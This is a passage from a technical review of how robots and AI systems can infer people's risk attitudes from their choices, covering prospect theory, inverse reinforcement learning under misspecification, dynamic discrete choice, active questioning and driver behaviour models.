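This sum is zero for every $Z$ only if the envelope is a single distribution. For the most cautious of the three drivers Singh and colleagues examined, the envelope gave braking a probability between about 0.5 and 0.85. This driver would treat a 10-point penalty whenever the leader brakes as a loss of 8.5, but a 10-point reward for the same event as a gain of only 5. Someone who simply believed that the leader brakes 85% of the time would value both at 8.5. Driving data may contain something close to this test, because it is bad for a driver who follows closely when the leader brakes, but it helps one who has fallen too far behind.

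Telling CPT's weights apart from beliefs requires the same reversal. For a gamble with two possible gains, the weights $w^{+}(p)$ and $1-w^{+}(p)$ add up to 1, so they could equally be beliefs. But CPT attaches $w^{+}(p)$ to the better outcome, whichever event produces it. With the 1992 median parameters, someone betting on a fair coin gives winning a weight of about 0.42, whether they bet on heads or tails. These weights can't both be beliefs, because the probabilities of heads and tails must add up to 1.

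### Every reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They describe a person as a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and the planner $p$ turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's abilities and biases. They assume the observer knows the environment perfectly and knows what the person would do in every state.

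Even this observer can't rule out any reward function. For every policy $\pi$ and reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R)=\pi$, because a planner can ignore its input and always produce $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier result about the loss from acting under such ignorance. For any policy the observer follows on the person's behalf, some reward function makes that policy's loss at least half the largest loss that any policy could have under any reward function.

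Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem, because some of the simplest are absurd. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. For the warehouse worker, one such explanation would be that the worker wants nothing and takes the long route out of habit. Another would be that the worker finds each step of that route rewarding in itself. Reversing both the reward and the planner also leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. The result would describe a worker who wants to spill the load but always chooses the action that least serves that aim.

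The first result is a theorem, but the argument about simplicity depends on the programming language. A contrived language could give the sensible explanation the shortest program, so Armstrong and Mindermann make their claim only for "reasonable" languages and call the relevant propositions semi-formal. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the person's reward or planner that an observer can't get from observation alone.

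Robot designers already make such assumptions. For example, a CPT model with a positive rationality coefficient can't represent a worker who wants a spill and always fails to cause one. This makes the theorem less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds. But excluding absurd planners doesn't eliminate any of the four explanations in the table, because none of them is absurd.

### How much a wrong model matters

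A robot has to assume some model of people. Skalse and Abate don't expect any such model to be perfectly accurate, so they ask which errors matter and how much error researchers have to remove. They take up this problem in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the errors that a wide class of behavioural models can tolerate. The class includes perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal-entropy maximisation, which extends the noisily rational model to sequences of actions.

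A robot can assume the wrong coefficient for a noisily rational person without doing harm. If the true coefficient is 2 and the robot assumes 1, it will infer reward differences twice as large as the true ones but still rank every gamble correctly. Assuming the wrong risk attitude is worse. If the worker is risk-averse and the robot assumes expected-cost minimisation with the correct coefficient, it will infer that a spill costs 80 points instead of 20. It would then give up 50 points to prevent a certain spill, which no risk attitude could justify, because a certain spill involves no risk.

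Chan and colleagues measured this kind of damage with simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward and so an inferred one can't be checked. They started with value iteration and changed one part at a time to represent biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion. Their random test environments had 10 states and 2 actions. Three of the states carried unknown rewards with 4 possible values each, which makes 64 possible reward functions. The robot watched up to 30 actions and updated a probability for each function.

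They measured the robot's learning by its log loss, $-\ln P(\theta^*)$, where $\theta^*$ is the true reward function. If all 64 reward functions are equally likely initially, a robot that learns nothing has a loss of $\ln 64\approx4.16$. A robot that becomes confident in a false reward has a higher loss, and Chan and colleagues found that this could happen when the robot treated a systematically biased person as noisily rational. More data wouldn't help, because each action would be further evidence for the false reward. They also found evidence that a model with the right type of bias still does better than the noisily rational model when its parameters are somewhat wrong.

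They also found, more surprisingly, that a robot can learn more easily from a biased person than from a rational one if it knows the bias. Suppose the robot in the warehouse example doesn't know whether a spill costs 5 or 20 points. A worker who minimises expected cost takes the short way in both cases, so the robot can't tell from the choice which cost is right. A worker who judges by the worst quarter of cases takes the short way if a spill costs 5 and the long way if it costs 20, so the robot can learn the cost from a single error-free choice.

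In the random environments, every type of bias except prospect bias had at least one setting that made inference better than it was with a perfectly rational person. Prospect bias applies a logarithmic curve and a loss-aversion coefficient to each reward. This version has no probability weighting, so it tests only part of prospect theory. It is also equivalent to changing the reward, which may be why it added no information. The best result came from optimism, which raises the probability of good outcomes. The same formula with the opposite sign raises the probability of bad outcomes, as a cautious person would. These results are encouraging for risk-sensitive models, but only if the robot already knows which bias the person has.

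### Known rewards and changing odds

Economists have worked on the same problem for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares economists' methods with IRL. In a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, a person's policy has 10 free numbers, one for each state, but Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns that an observer would have to infer across the person's rewards, beliefs about what each action leads to and discount factor.

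A perfect fit is therefore easy to achieve. Rawat and Rust describe an observer who sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of its observed probability. For the worker, this gives the long way a reward of $\ln 0.88\approx-0.13$ and the short way $\ln 0.12\approx-2.1$. The exponential formula with a coefficient of 1 then reproduces the worker's behaviour exactly. But these rewards don't depend on spills, so the model will make the same prediction even if the load becomes cheaper or the floor safer.

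Less obviously artificial rewards can fail in the same way. If $r$ explains the behaviour, so does

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}h(s')\,p(s'\mid s,a)-h(s),$$

where $\beta$ is the discount factor, $p$ gives the probabilities of the next states and $h$ is any function of the state. The added terms cancel out along a path, so they don't affect which actions are best. They cancel only for the original $p$, however. If the odds change and the robot keeps using $r_h$, it can predict behaviour that the person with reward $r$ would never show.

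Rawat and Rust describe several ways to deal with this ambiguity. Observers can assume that people know the true probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. They can fix the reward of one action in every state, although a wrong value will distort everything else they infer and the model will still fit perfectly. They can also watch people in more than one environment. Earlier work proved that if the odds and the discount factor are known, two environments with sufficiently different odds identify the rewards up to a constant. Some predictions about new situations hold even when the rewards remain partly unknown.

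Researchers can infer people's beliefs from their choices when the rewards are known. In a 2025 study that Rawat and Rust describe, Anderson and colleagues inferred what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning a game. They assumed a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and restricted the form the beliefs could take. That reward is hard to dispute, whereas in a cup-stacking study a participant may want to see the tower stand as well as earn points.

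In the tennis example, attitudes to risk also can't distort the inferred beliefs, as long as the player judges the chance of winning the whole game. The game has only two final outcomes, so a player who wants to win prefers the higher chance of winning, whatever the shape of their utility function. An experimenter could first give people choices with two outcomes to learn their beliefs, then add a third outcome to learn their attitude to risk.

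### Choosing what to ask

The third outcome is needed to tell risk measures apart. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* explains that if costs can take only two values, an agent who makes no errors always picks the action with the lower chance of the higher cost. Agents with very different risk measures then make the same choices, however many questions they answer.

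With three possible costs, one well-chosen question can separate two risk attitudes. Suppose one option has a 50% chance of costing 0.5, the other has a 20% chance of costing 1, and both otherwise cost nothing. A person who judges options by their average cost in the worst quarter of cases scores them at 0.5 and 0.8 and picks the first, while a person who uses the worst half scores them at 0.5 and 0.4 and picks the second.

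The paper proves that such a question exists for any two different candidates, where a candidate combines a cost function with a risk measure. The proof requires at least three states with different costs, costs scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a risk measure that doesn't put unlimited weight on the very worst cases. After $N$ answers, the method gives candidate $\ell$ the probability

$$Q_N(\ell)\propto\exp\left(-k\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Phi_n(\ell)\right).$$

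Here $\Phi_n(\ell)$ is the extra risk that the agent's $n$th answer would carry if candidate $\ell$ were right, and $k$ sets how quickly the candidates' probabilities change. If the person in the example picks the second option, the extra risk is 0.3 for the worst-quarter candidate and zero for the worst-half candidate. With $k=4$, the value in the paper's first experiment, the probability of the worst-half candidate rises from 50% to 77%.

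The method can pick the next question at random or choose the one that best separates the leading candidates. In simulations with 36 candidates, random questions took up to 5,000 rounds to identify the right one, and chosen questions were much faster. However, the simulated agent never made errors, which made the task easier. In longer tasks, the method also had to infer a discount factor along with the cost function and the risk measure. It succeeded, though more slowly, so good questions can in principle separate caution from short-sightedness. The method can't separate caution from wrong beliefs, because it assumes that the agent accepts the stated probabilities.

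When the researchers left the agent's true attitude out of the list of candidates, the chosen questions led the method to the closest available candidate, with no warning that the list was incomplete. If someone's true motive was a private cost and every candidate was a risk measure, the method could presumably become just as confident.

A robot car can choose its own manoeuvres to learn about other drivers without questioning them. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and colleagues use this to speed up the method that cuts away parts of the probability simplex. Many observed actions are redundant because they cut in nearly the same direction as earlier ones. The algorithm predicts the directions of the cuts that might follow each manoeuvre the lead car could make, and favours manoeuvres that should lead to new directions.

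*Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests this on six randomly generated systems with simulated experts, running each method 30 times per system. Predictions improved faster with active learning, and results varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with human drivers, because people tend to change their driving style from one run to the next. Instead, they recorded ordinary sessions and checked afterwards which manoeuvres the active learning algorithm would have favoured. At the most informative moment they report, it would have made the lead car accelerate with probability 0.42, compared with 0.40 under the fixed scheme, which is little evidence of a large gain. The 0.40 may also be wrong, because the probabilities printed for the fixed scheme add up to 1.1.

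Inferring the envelope faster doesn't settle whether it reflects risk attitude or beliefs. Chen and colleagues call the same driver risk-seeking for keeping up a high speed while rapidly approaching the lead car, but their explanation is that the driver considered braking unlikely, which is a belief. Active learning could make the two harder to separate. If the lead car accelerates more often because accelerating is informative, the driver has good reason to expect acceleration, but the method assumes that the envelope stays the same.

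### People who are learning or simply make mistakes

Beliefs also change as people gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning which actions are good. The observer sees the learner's actions but not the learner's rewards.

How much an observer can find out depends on how the person learns. A no-regret learner is one whose average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can learn this person's best action by guessing that it is whatever they did last. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much better that action is than the others. In the worst case, the error in the estimated rewards never shrinks, however long the observer watches.

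A learner who keeps making Boltzmann-style errors reveals more about the rewards. If the learner's reward estimates converge on the truth, the observer can count how often they take each action and invert the exponential formula. When a worker takes the long way 88% of the time, the observer can infer a reward difference of 2 points, but if the worker always took it, the observer could infer only which way they prefer. This is guaranteed to work only if the observer knows the rationality coefficient and fixes the sum of the rewards. If the observer assumed a coefficient half as large, they would infer a difference of 4 points from the same frequencies.

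This makes attitudes to risk harder to measure in people who learn quickly and then stop making errors. Telling one attitude from another often requires knowing the size of a preference, unless the experimenter can vary the odds until the person switches choices. The result also doesn't cover risk-sensitive people, since both kinds of learner in the paper try to maximise ordinary expected reward.

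In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) replace a model of errors with an upper limit $\epsilon$, specified for each demonstrator, on how much expected reward the person's behaviour loses. They keep every reward function for which the loss stays within that limit, and combine the limits from several demonstrators.

The warehouse example shows a simplified version. Let $L$ be the unknown penalty for a spill, and suppose the other penalties are known. A worker who takes the long way loses $4-(2+0.05L)$ points on average compared with the short way. If the observer assumes the worker loses nothing, $L$ must be at least 40, which excludes the true value of 20. If the observer allows a loss of up to 1 point, $L$ must be at least 20. If a colleague takes the short way and the observer allows a loss of up to half a point, $L$ can't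 exceed 50. From the two workers' choices, the observer can narrow $L$ to between 20 and 50 without a theory of why one of them is cautious.

Kim and colleagues prove that the set of possible rewards can only shrink as more demonstrators are added, and that under suitable conditions it approaches the set that would make the best policy optimal. One of their guarantees doesn't need any demonstrator to be near-optimal if the demonstrations cover enough different behaviour. These results all assume that the declared limits are high enough to keep the true reward in the set. In the example, a limit of 0.9 points would exclude it. Choosing a safe limit requires some idea of how much reward a person loses by being cautious, which is close to what the observer wanted to find out. The method also assumes that demonstrators share the same rewards, so it can't handle a case where only one worker finds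 spills embarrassing.

### Predicting people and serving them

A robot that only has to stay out of the worker's way can mostly ignore these distinctions. If it predicts that the worker will take the long route 88% of the time, it will make the same plan under all four explanations. But the explanations lead to different predictions when the load, the odds or the worker's information changes, so the reason for the worker's choice then matters. An autonomous car that learned about drivers on dry roads has the same problem when it rains.

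The reason matters even more when the robot acts for the person. Suppose the robot takes over the next 100 loads, with the same costs and the same chance of a spill. Copying the worker would cost 400 points. Always taking the short way would cost 300 on average, but whether the worker would want that depends on why they took the long way:

- If the worker misjudged the odds or didn't look beyond the gate, the short way serves them better, and the robot can tell them why.
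- If each spill costs the worker 80 points, the short way costs 600 on average, and the robot should keep to the long way.
- If the worker is risk-averse and judges the total over all 100 loads, the short way is probably better. The worst quarter of cases averages about 358 points, because spills spread out over many trips. If the worker judges each trip separately, the long way is still better.

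A robot can predict a person's choices perfectly and still serve them badly by copying those choices. The assistive robot in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* instead treats all caution as a bias to correct. This can do as much harm if the person is cautious because of a downside that the designer left out of the reward function.

The robot can sometimes act without being certain of the reason for the worker's choice. Suppose it has narrowed the possibilities down to a wrong probability and a private cost. On average, switching to the short way saves 100 points in the first case and loses 200 in the second, so the robot should switch only if it considers the wrong probability more than twice as likely as the private cost. Telling the worker the true odds and seeing which way they go next would be an easy way to find out which explanation is right.

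## Whether risk attitudes change with the situation, and whether the models capture it

The warehouse worker had the same attitude to risk on every trip. A real worker might become more careful after spilling a load, or take chances when running late. A robot that learned the worker's habits on a calm morning could then predict badly in the afternoon, even if its model fitted the morning's choices well.

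In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli imagine a person who has already earned either nothing or 1,000 euros and must choose between a certain 50 euros and a gamble on 150. They expect most people to take the certain 50 if they have earned nothing and to gamble if they have earned 1,000. One way to measure this change is to find the lowest chance of winning at which the person would gamble. This threshold is one third for someone who maximises expected money. If a person's threshold is 58% with nothing earned and 34% with 1,000 euros, their attitude to risk depends on how much they have already earned.

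*Probabilistic risk sensitivity and loss aversion in cumulative prospect theory* (Vaidanis and Kountouris, 2026) builds a measure of risk sensitivity from such thresholds. This measure can give different results from those based on the curvature of the utility function, particularly when people distort probabilities. To test whether risk attitudes change with the situation, an experimenter should therefore decide in advance which measure has to change.

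A person whose risk attitude is fixed can also switch between caution and boldness, as CPT predicts for the maze players who chased a rare prize but avoided a rare loss. To show that the attitude itself depends on the situation, an experimenter has to change only the person's situation and keep the odds and payoffs the same. A model that lets the attitude vary should then predict new choices better than a risk-sensitive model with a fixed attitude. Predicting better than a risk-neutral model is not enough, because any risk-sensitive model might do that.

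### What fixed rules can and can't represent

The table gives the threshold that each of several fixed rules predicts for this choice. In the last column, the payoffs are 500 and 1,500 euros instead of 50 and 150.

| Rule | Nothing won yet | 1,000 euros won | 1,000 euros won, payoffs ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| CVaR, worst half | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| CPT, 1992 medians, each choice valued afresh | 42% | 42% | 42% |
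| CPT, 1992 medians, total valued from the start | 42% | 33% | 35% |
| Expected utility of the total, square root | 58% | 34% | 39% |

The thresholds for expected reward and CVaR never change, because both are coherent risk measures. Translation invariance cancels the effect of earlier winnings, and positive homogeneity cancels the effect of larger stakes. No coherent risk measure can therefore represent someone who takes more risk after winning, or less when the stakes rise.

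This holds if the person assesses the risk afresh at each choice. Someone who commits in advance to a plan that minimises the CVaR of the total can respond to earlier results. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, such a plan has a fixed number $s$. When the outcomes are rewards, $s$ acts as a target, and only shortfalls below it count. Suppose the target is 1,000 euros. With 950 in hand, the person takes the sure 50, which reaches the target exactly. With 1,000 in hand, neither option can fall short, so both are equally good under the plan. With nothing in hand, every outcome falls short, so the person maximises expected money. Singh and colleagues' nested measures don't produce this pattern because they reassess the risk at each stage.

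A designer could also give each state its own risk envelope, since the axioms restrict how a person assesses costs within a state but not how that assessment varies between states. Singh and colleagues fitted one envelope per driver. Their model mispredicted a cautious driver at large following distances, which might mean that the envelope should depend on following distance, but four moments are too few to tell.

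With CPT, the threshold depends on what the person counts as a gain. Kwon and colleagues and Tian and colleagues fix the reference point at zero and value only what the next action and later ones will bring, so earlier winnings don't affect the choice. The size of the stakes doesn't affect the threshold either, because with a power curve, scaling the stakes multiplies the value of both options by the same factor. If the person instead values everything won since the start, the threshold falls from 42% to 33%. The CPT parameters are the same in both cases, but the reference point, relative to the new choice, has moved from zero to minus 1,000 euros.

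Other models make the attitude itself a function of the state. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes an example in which a person seeks risk below a wealth target and avoids it above. The example uses an entropic rule, which in its simplest form values an uncertain reward $X$ at

$$-\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\eta X}\right].$$

A positive $\eta$ means risk aversion and a negative $\eta$ means risk seeking. A gamble with an equal chance of 10 points or nothing is worth 3.8 points when $\eta=0.1$ and 6.2 points when $\eta=-0.1$. A person whose $\eta$ changes sign at the target would therefore value the same gamble differently above and below the target.

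In the same paper's model of consumption habits, a person becomes less risk-averse as their surplus grows, whereas the person in the wealth-target example becomes more risk-averse as they get richer. The theory allows both, so only data can show which is closer to the truth. In the wealth-target example, wealth also affects how the person values present and future rewards, so an observer could easily mistake a change in patience for a change in risk attitude.

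### Wins, losses and stable traits

Earlier wins and losses seem to affect people's choices about risk. In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, Thaler and Johnson (1990) found that people were more willing to gamble after a win, as if they were playing with the casino's money. After a loss, they were often less willing, unless the gamble gave them a chance to break even.

CPT explains part of this if people value their total gain or loss since the start. With the 1992 median parameters, someone with no earlier gains or losses values an equal chance of winning 30 dollars or losing 20 at about $-5.9$ and refuses it. After winning 100 dollars, the same person accepts, because the gamble is worth 57.9 and stopping is worth 57.5. Losing 20 dollars would now only make a gain smaller, so loss aversion no longer applies. CPT predicts that the person would also accept after losing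 100 dollars, because the gamble is worth $-120.7$ and stopping is worth $-129.5$. But Thaler and Johnson found that people were more cautious after a loss when the gamble couldn't win it back, as is the case here. Keeping the reference point at the start therefore predicts choices correctly after wins, but not after some losses.

There is also good evidence for a stable trait. Frey and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave a large group of adults many measures of risk-taking, including behavioural tasks and self-reports. People's behaviour in the tasks agreed poorly with what they said about themselves. However, the self-reports shared a general factor that was highly reliable over six months.

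*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites further work in which parameters from laboratory tasks correlated weakly with questionnaires and were not very stable between sessions. Measurement noise could explain the instability. If half the variance in each measurement is noise, two sessions will correlate at only 0.5 even if nobody's attitude changes. That much noise would produce roughly the correlation of 0.55 that Tversky and Kahneman found between repeated valuations.

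A trait can also be stable while attitudes vary with the situation. If everyone becomes twice as cautious near a hazard, the people who were most cautious away from it will still be the most cautious. A robot could then use a person's general caution as a first estimate and adjust it for the situation. This would be much easier than learning a separate attitude for every state, because the adjustment could come from other people's data.

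People's risk attitudes can appear to change with how they learn the odds. People who read the odds tend to give rare outcomes too much weight, while people who learn the odds from experience often act as if they gave rare outcomes too little. This is partly because a small sample often misses rare outcomes. Someone who tries an action ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs 5% of the time, and may then take a risk they would have refused after reading the odds, even though their attitude is the same. A robot that fits its model to answers about stated probabilities may therefore predict too much caution from a driver who has crossed the same junction for years without an accident.

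In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) presented a dataset of over 240,000 human judgments on more than 13,000 choices between gambles. They argued that earlier datasets were too small for standard machine learning to improve much on psychological theories, because human choices are so noisy. Whether machine learning predicts better than psychological theories may also depend on the test, though. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes a prediction competition in which fairly generic machine-learning models beat psychological theories after training on only 210 pairs of gambles.

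Peterson and colleagues (2021) then used data on this larger scale to compare theories, in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. Models predicted choices better when the value of a gamble could depend on the alternative, which CPT doesn't allow because it values each gamble separately. This is evidence against one fixed valuation of each gamble. But we can infer little from it about whether the same person would answer the same problem differently after a loss, because the alternative gamble is part of the choice, whereas winnings, fatigue and distance to a hazard are part of the person's situation.

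### Drivers who become defensive

Traffic researchers have built models in which drivers respond differently as danger approaches. Al-Haideri, Ismail and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Safety-Relevant Dimension of Driver Behaviour*, assume that a driver is always in a mixture of two states. In the defensive state, the driver brakes in response to nearby vehicles and steers away from threats. In the neutral state, the driver mainly follows a smooth path. The probability of the defensive state is

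$$P(\text{defensive})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(3.54-\dfrac{13.77}{1+c}\right)},$$

where $c$ is the number of seconds until a collision if both vehicles keep their present speed and direction. This gives a probability of about 97% at one second, 50% at 2.9 seconds and 9% at ten seconds.

The researchers fitted the model to 8,813 observations, one second apart, of cars interacting at a German roundabout. On average (geometric mean), the model assigned a probability of 20.5% to the movement a driver made, compared with 17.9% for a one-state model. The one-state model had seven parameters, the same as the number of different variables in the two states, so it may well have included the same responses to nearby vehicles. If so, the improvement suggests that drivers' responses change with the time to collision in a way that one set of weights can't reproduce.

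The choice of danger measures mattered more than having two states. The model uses time to collision to set the driver's state, and a combined measure of distance and time to set how strongly a defensive driver brakes. When the researchers swapped these measures, the model's gain in log-likelihood over the one-state model fell to about 7% of its original size. The swapped version also left out the direction of the threat, so the swap may not explain the whole drop.

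It's harder to say whether the model captures a risk attitude. It contains no gambles, only probabilities of movements given the scene. A driver whose cost function rises steeply as a collision approaches will brake harder near other cars even if their attitude to risk stays the same. The time to collision determines the state, so the hazard and the supposed attitude always change together. A better test would compare wet and dry roads with the same time to collision, or look at drivers who had just had a near miss.

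The model can't represent the effect of a near miss, because it treats successive choices by the same driver as independent. Al-Haideri and colleagues tried adding a term for whether the driver had probably been defensive one second earlier, but the estimation failed.

Only the neutral state was tested in new situations. When the other vehicle was moving away, the neutral state's average error in predicted position was 5.00 metres, compared with 4.84 for a model fitted to that kind of traffic. On an empty road the errors were 5.33 and 5.12 metres. These results suggest that the neutral weights describe ordinary driving reasonably well. Al-Haideri and colleagues regard this as indirect support for the defensive state too, but a model that describes relaxed drivers correctly can still be wrong about frightened ones. They compared the full two-state model only with the one-state model, on the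 data used to fit both. They did not compare it with a fixed risk-sensitive model on held-out data.

Kashifi (2025), in *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions*, lets a driver switch between free driving, ordinary following and a more cautious regime. The model calculates an acceleration for each regime and uses the lowest. In the cautious regime, the acceleration is

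$$a\left[1-\frac{1}{1-\delta}\left(\frac{vT}{s}\right)^{\gamma}\right],$$

where $a$ is the maximum acceleration, $v$ is the speed, $s$ the distance to the car ahead and $T$ the driver's preferred time gap. A higher risk sensitivity $\delta$ means more caution, and $\gamma$ sets how sharply the driver reacts.

Suppose a car follows another at the same speed, 10 metres per second, with a gap of 20 metres, a preferred time gap of 1.5 seconds and a minimum distance of 2 metres. With $\gamma=3$ and $\delta=0.6$, the cautious rule applies and the car slows slightly. If $\delta$ is 0.2 instead, the ordinary following rule applies and the car accelerates. The same driver can also switch between the rules as the gap changes, but $\delta$ stays constant. A fixed risk attitude therefore produces the changes in behaviour that are described as adaptation.

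Kashifi used data from 32 people who drove in a simulator, once normally and once while talking on a handheld phone. He fitted the model to 22 drivers and validated it on the other 10. The average $\delta$ was 0.59 in normal driving and 0.60 on the phone, while the preferred time gap rose from 1.29 to 1.55 seconds. This might suggest that the drivers' risk attitude stayed stable and that they kept a longer gap on the phone for other reasons.

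However, $\delta$ and $T$ are hard to separate because, in the cautious regime, they affect behaviour only through $T^{\gamma}/(1-\delta)$. With $\gamma=3$, a driver with $\delta=0.6$ and a preferred gap of 1.5 seconds acts exactly like one with $\delta=0.2$ and a preferred gap of about 1.9 seconds. The two drivers can be told apart only by how they drive in the other regimes. The fitted values of $\delta$ also had standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.26, about the same as random numbers spread evenly over the allowed range of 0 to 0.9. Drivers may really differ that much, or the data may be too weak to estimate each driver's $\delta$ well.

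The model did predict better than a version without $\delta$ and $\gamma$. Its average error in spacing during validation fell from 3.63 to 2.63 metres for normal driving and from 3.21 to 2.32 metres for phone driving. On recordings from a Californian freeway, the error fell by about 10%, from 5.32 to 4.81 metres. But the simpler model had no risk parameter, so Kashifi's comparison shows only the value of adding the cautious regime, not of letting risk sensitivity change. He could have tested the latter by fitting $\delta$ to each driver's normal trip, using it to predict the phone trip, and checking whether a different $\delta$ did any better.

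*Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes drivers' decisions in emergencies with a drift-diffusion model, in which a driver gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then acts. The threshold depends on speed, distance and the driver's risk sensitivity. In their simulator, 54 of 58 drivers braked when another car cut in, but only 9 braked when a car ahead stopped abruptly, and the other 49 steered. A single attitude to risk could explain both results, because the chances of avoiding a crash by braking or by steering differ between the two situations.

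Huang and colleagues infer risk sensitivity from a driver's speed when braking begins and from forward and sideways acceleration, and they treat stronger reactions as greater sensitivity. This could misclassify a careless driver as risk-sensitive if he notices the danger late and has to brake hard. They compare their model with three standard traffic models, IDM, Gipps and MOBIL, so they don't test changing risk attitudes against a fixed one either.

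### Learning how winnings affect choices

Lazzati and Metelli use a more direct definition of risk attitude. They assume that a person chooses a policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[U\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\right)\right],$$

where $r_h$ is the reward at step $h$ and $U$ is an increasing utility function of the total. If $U$ is straight, the person is risk-neutral. If nothing in the environment is random, $U$ has no effect on the choice, because the highest total also has the highest utility.

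The utility function $U$ stays fixed, but the person's willingness to gamble can change because each new choice starts from a different point on the curve. With a square-root utility, someone with nothing turns down a 40% chance of 150 euros in favour of a sure 50, but switches to the gamble once they have about 70 euros. A policy that depends only on the current state and step can't represent this switch, so the algorithm includes the reward collected so far in the state and plans over this larger state space.

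To check whether people behave this way, the researchers asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-step task with monetary rewards, for each state, step and amount already collected. The participants knew exactly how the task worked. Ten of them let their choices depend on the amount collected, which a model that ignores past rewards can't reproduce.

The participants answered hypothetically and might choose differently with real winnings. Asking about each amount separately may also have encouraged them to think the amount should matter. Someone who was nearly indifferent might have given different answers at random, and the model doesn't allow for such errors because it assumes that people always follow an optimal policy. With 15 participants, the share of people whose choices depend on their winnings could plausibly be between about 40% and 90%.

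Many utility functions can fit a person's choices, even when those choices contain no errors. Suppose someone with no money prefers a sure 50 euros to a 40% chance of 150, but prefers the gamble when they have 1,000 euros. The utility functions $x^{0.5}$ and $x^{0.8}$ both fit these choices. But if the person has 200 euros and the chance of winning drops to 36%, the first predicts that they take the sure money and the second that they gamble. Lazzati and Metelli prove that such disagreements can arise when either the rewards or the odds change. They also prove that a person's optimal choices in every possible environment would determine $U$ uniquely, which suggests that a few well-chosen tasks could narrow it down considerably.

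The laboratory members answered questions about only one task. When the researchers ran their learning algorithm on these answers, it converged faster with large adjustments at each step, probably because so many utility functions fitted the answers. The speed of convergence measures how easily the algorithm finds a compatible curve, not how well that curve predicts a person's next choice. The count of ten out of 15 isn't a comparison with a fixed-parameter risk-sensitive model on held-out choices either. Such a comparison would need to distinguish fixed curves in which caution depends on winnings from those in which it doesn't. An exponential utility function is of the second kind, so it would be a good baseline for the first.

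### Looking further ahead instead

People can also become more or less cautious because they start looking further ahead. Suppose crossing a road gains a pedestrian 3 points immediately, but carries a 10% chance of losing 50 points in a collision four steps later. A pedestrian who looks three steps ahead sees only the gain and crosses. One who looks five steps ahead expects to lose 2 points and waits. Both maximise expected reward over the steps they consider. If the same pedestrian looks further ahead in some states than in others, an observer who assumes the pedestrian always considers every future step may think their attitude to risk keeps changing.

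Kim, Jeong and colleagues built this into IRL. They train several policies with the same reward function but different planning depths $h$, and then combine them:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_{h}p(h\mid s)\,\pi^{h}(a\mid s).$$

A small neural network learns the weights $p(h\mid s)$ from people's actions. The weights can therefore change from moment to moment, unlike the reasoning depth in Tian and colleagues' model, which is fixed throughout a path.

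The researchers used data from 52 people in a pedestrian-crossing game and 47 in a highway-driving game. They trained the models on most of the maps and traffic scenarios and tested them on the rest. The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched the person's.

| Model | Pedestrian | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
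| Several depths, weights fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Several depths, weights change with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct copying of actions | 68.9% | 79.4% |
| Rule based on time to collision | 48.5% | 79.4% |

Letting the weights change with the state improved accuracy by 3.0 and 4.3 percentage points over keeping them fixed within an episode. Both models used the same policies and had the same number of parameters. Models of changing risk attitude need this kind of comparison, although this one varies planning depth. The gains over standard IRL are larger, but they also include the benefit of having several policies.

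Models that learned no reward still predicted actions best. On the highway, direct copying and a simple rule based on time to collision each matched 79.4% of actions. One action may be so common there that a model does well by nearly always predicting it. A learned reward could be more useful than copying if the roads changed, but the test kept the same kinds of road and traffic.

The word "depth" also overstates what the model can capture, because each policy has a learned estimate of the value beyond its horizon, so even the shallowest can take a distant collision into account. In practice the policies behave differently, and the network may simply select the behaviour that suits the moment. Near another vehicle, people's behaviour shifted towards shallower policies in the pedestrian game but towards deeper ones on the highway. The deeper highway policies slowed down and changed lanes more,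 as a driver who became more risk-averse near other cars might also do.

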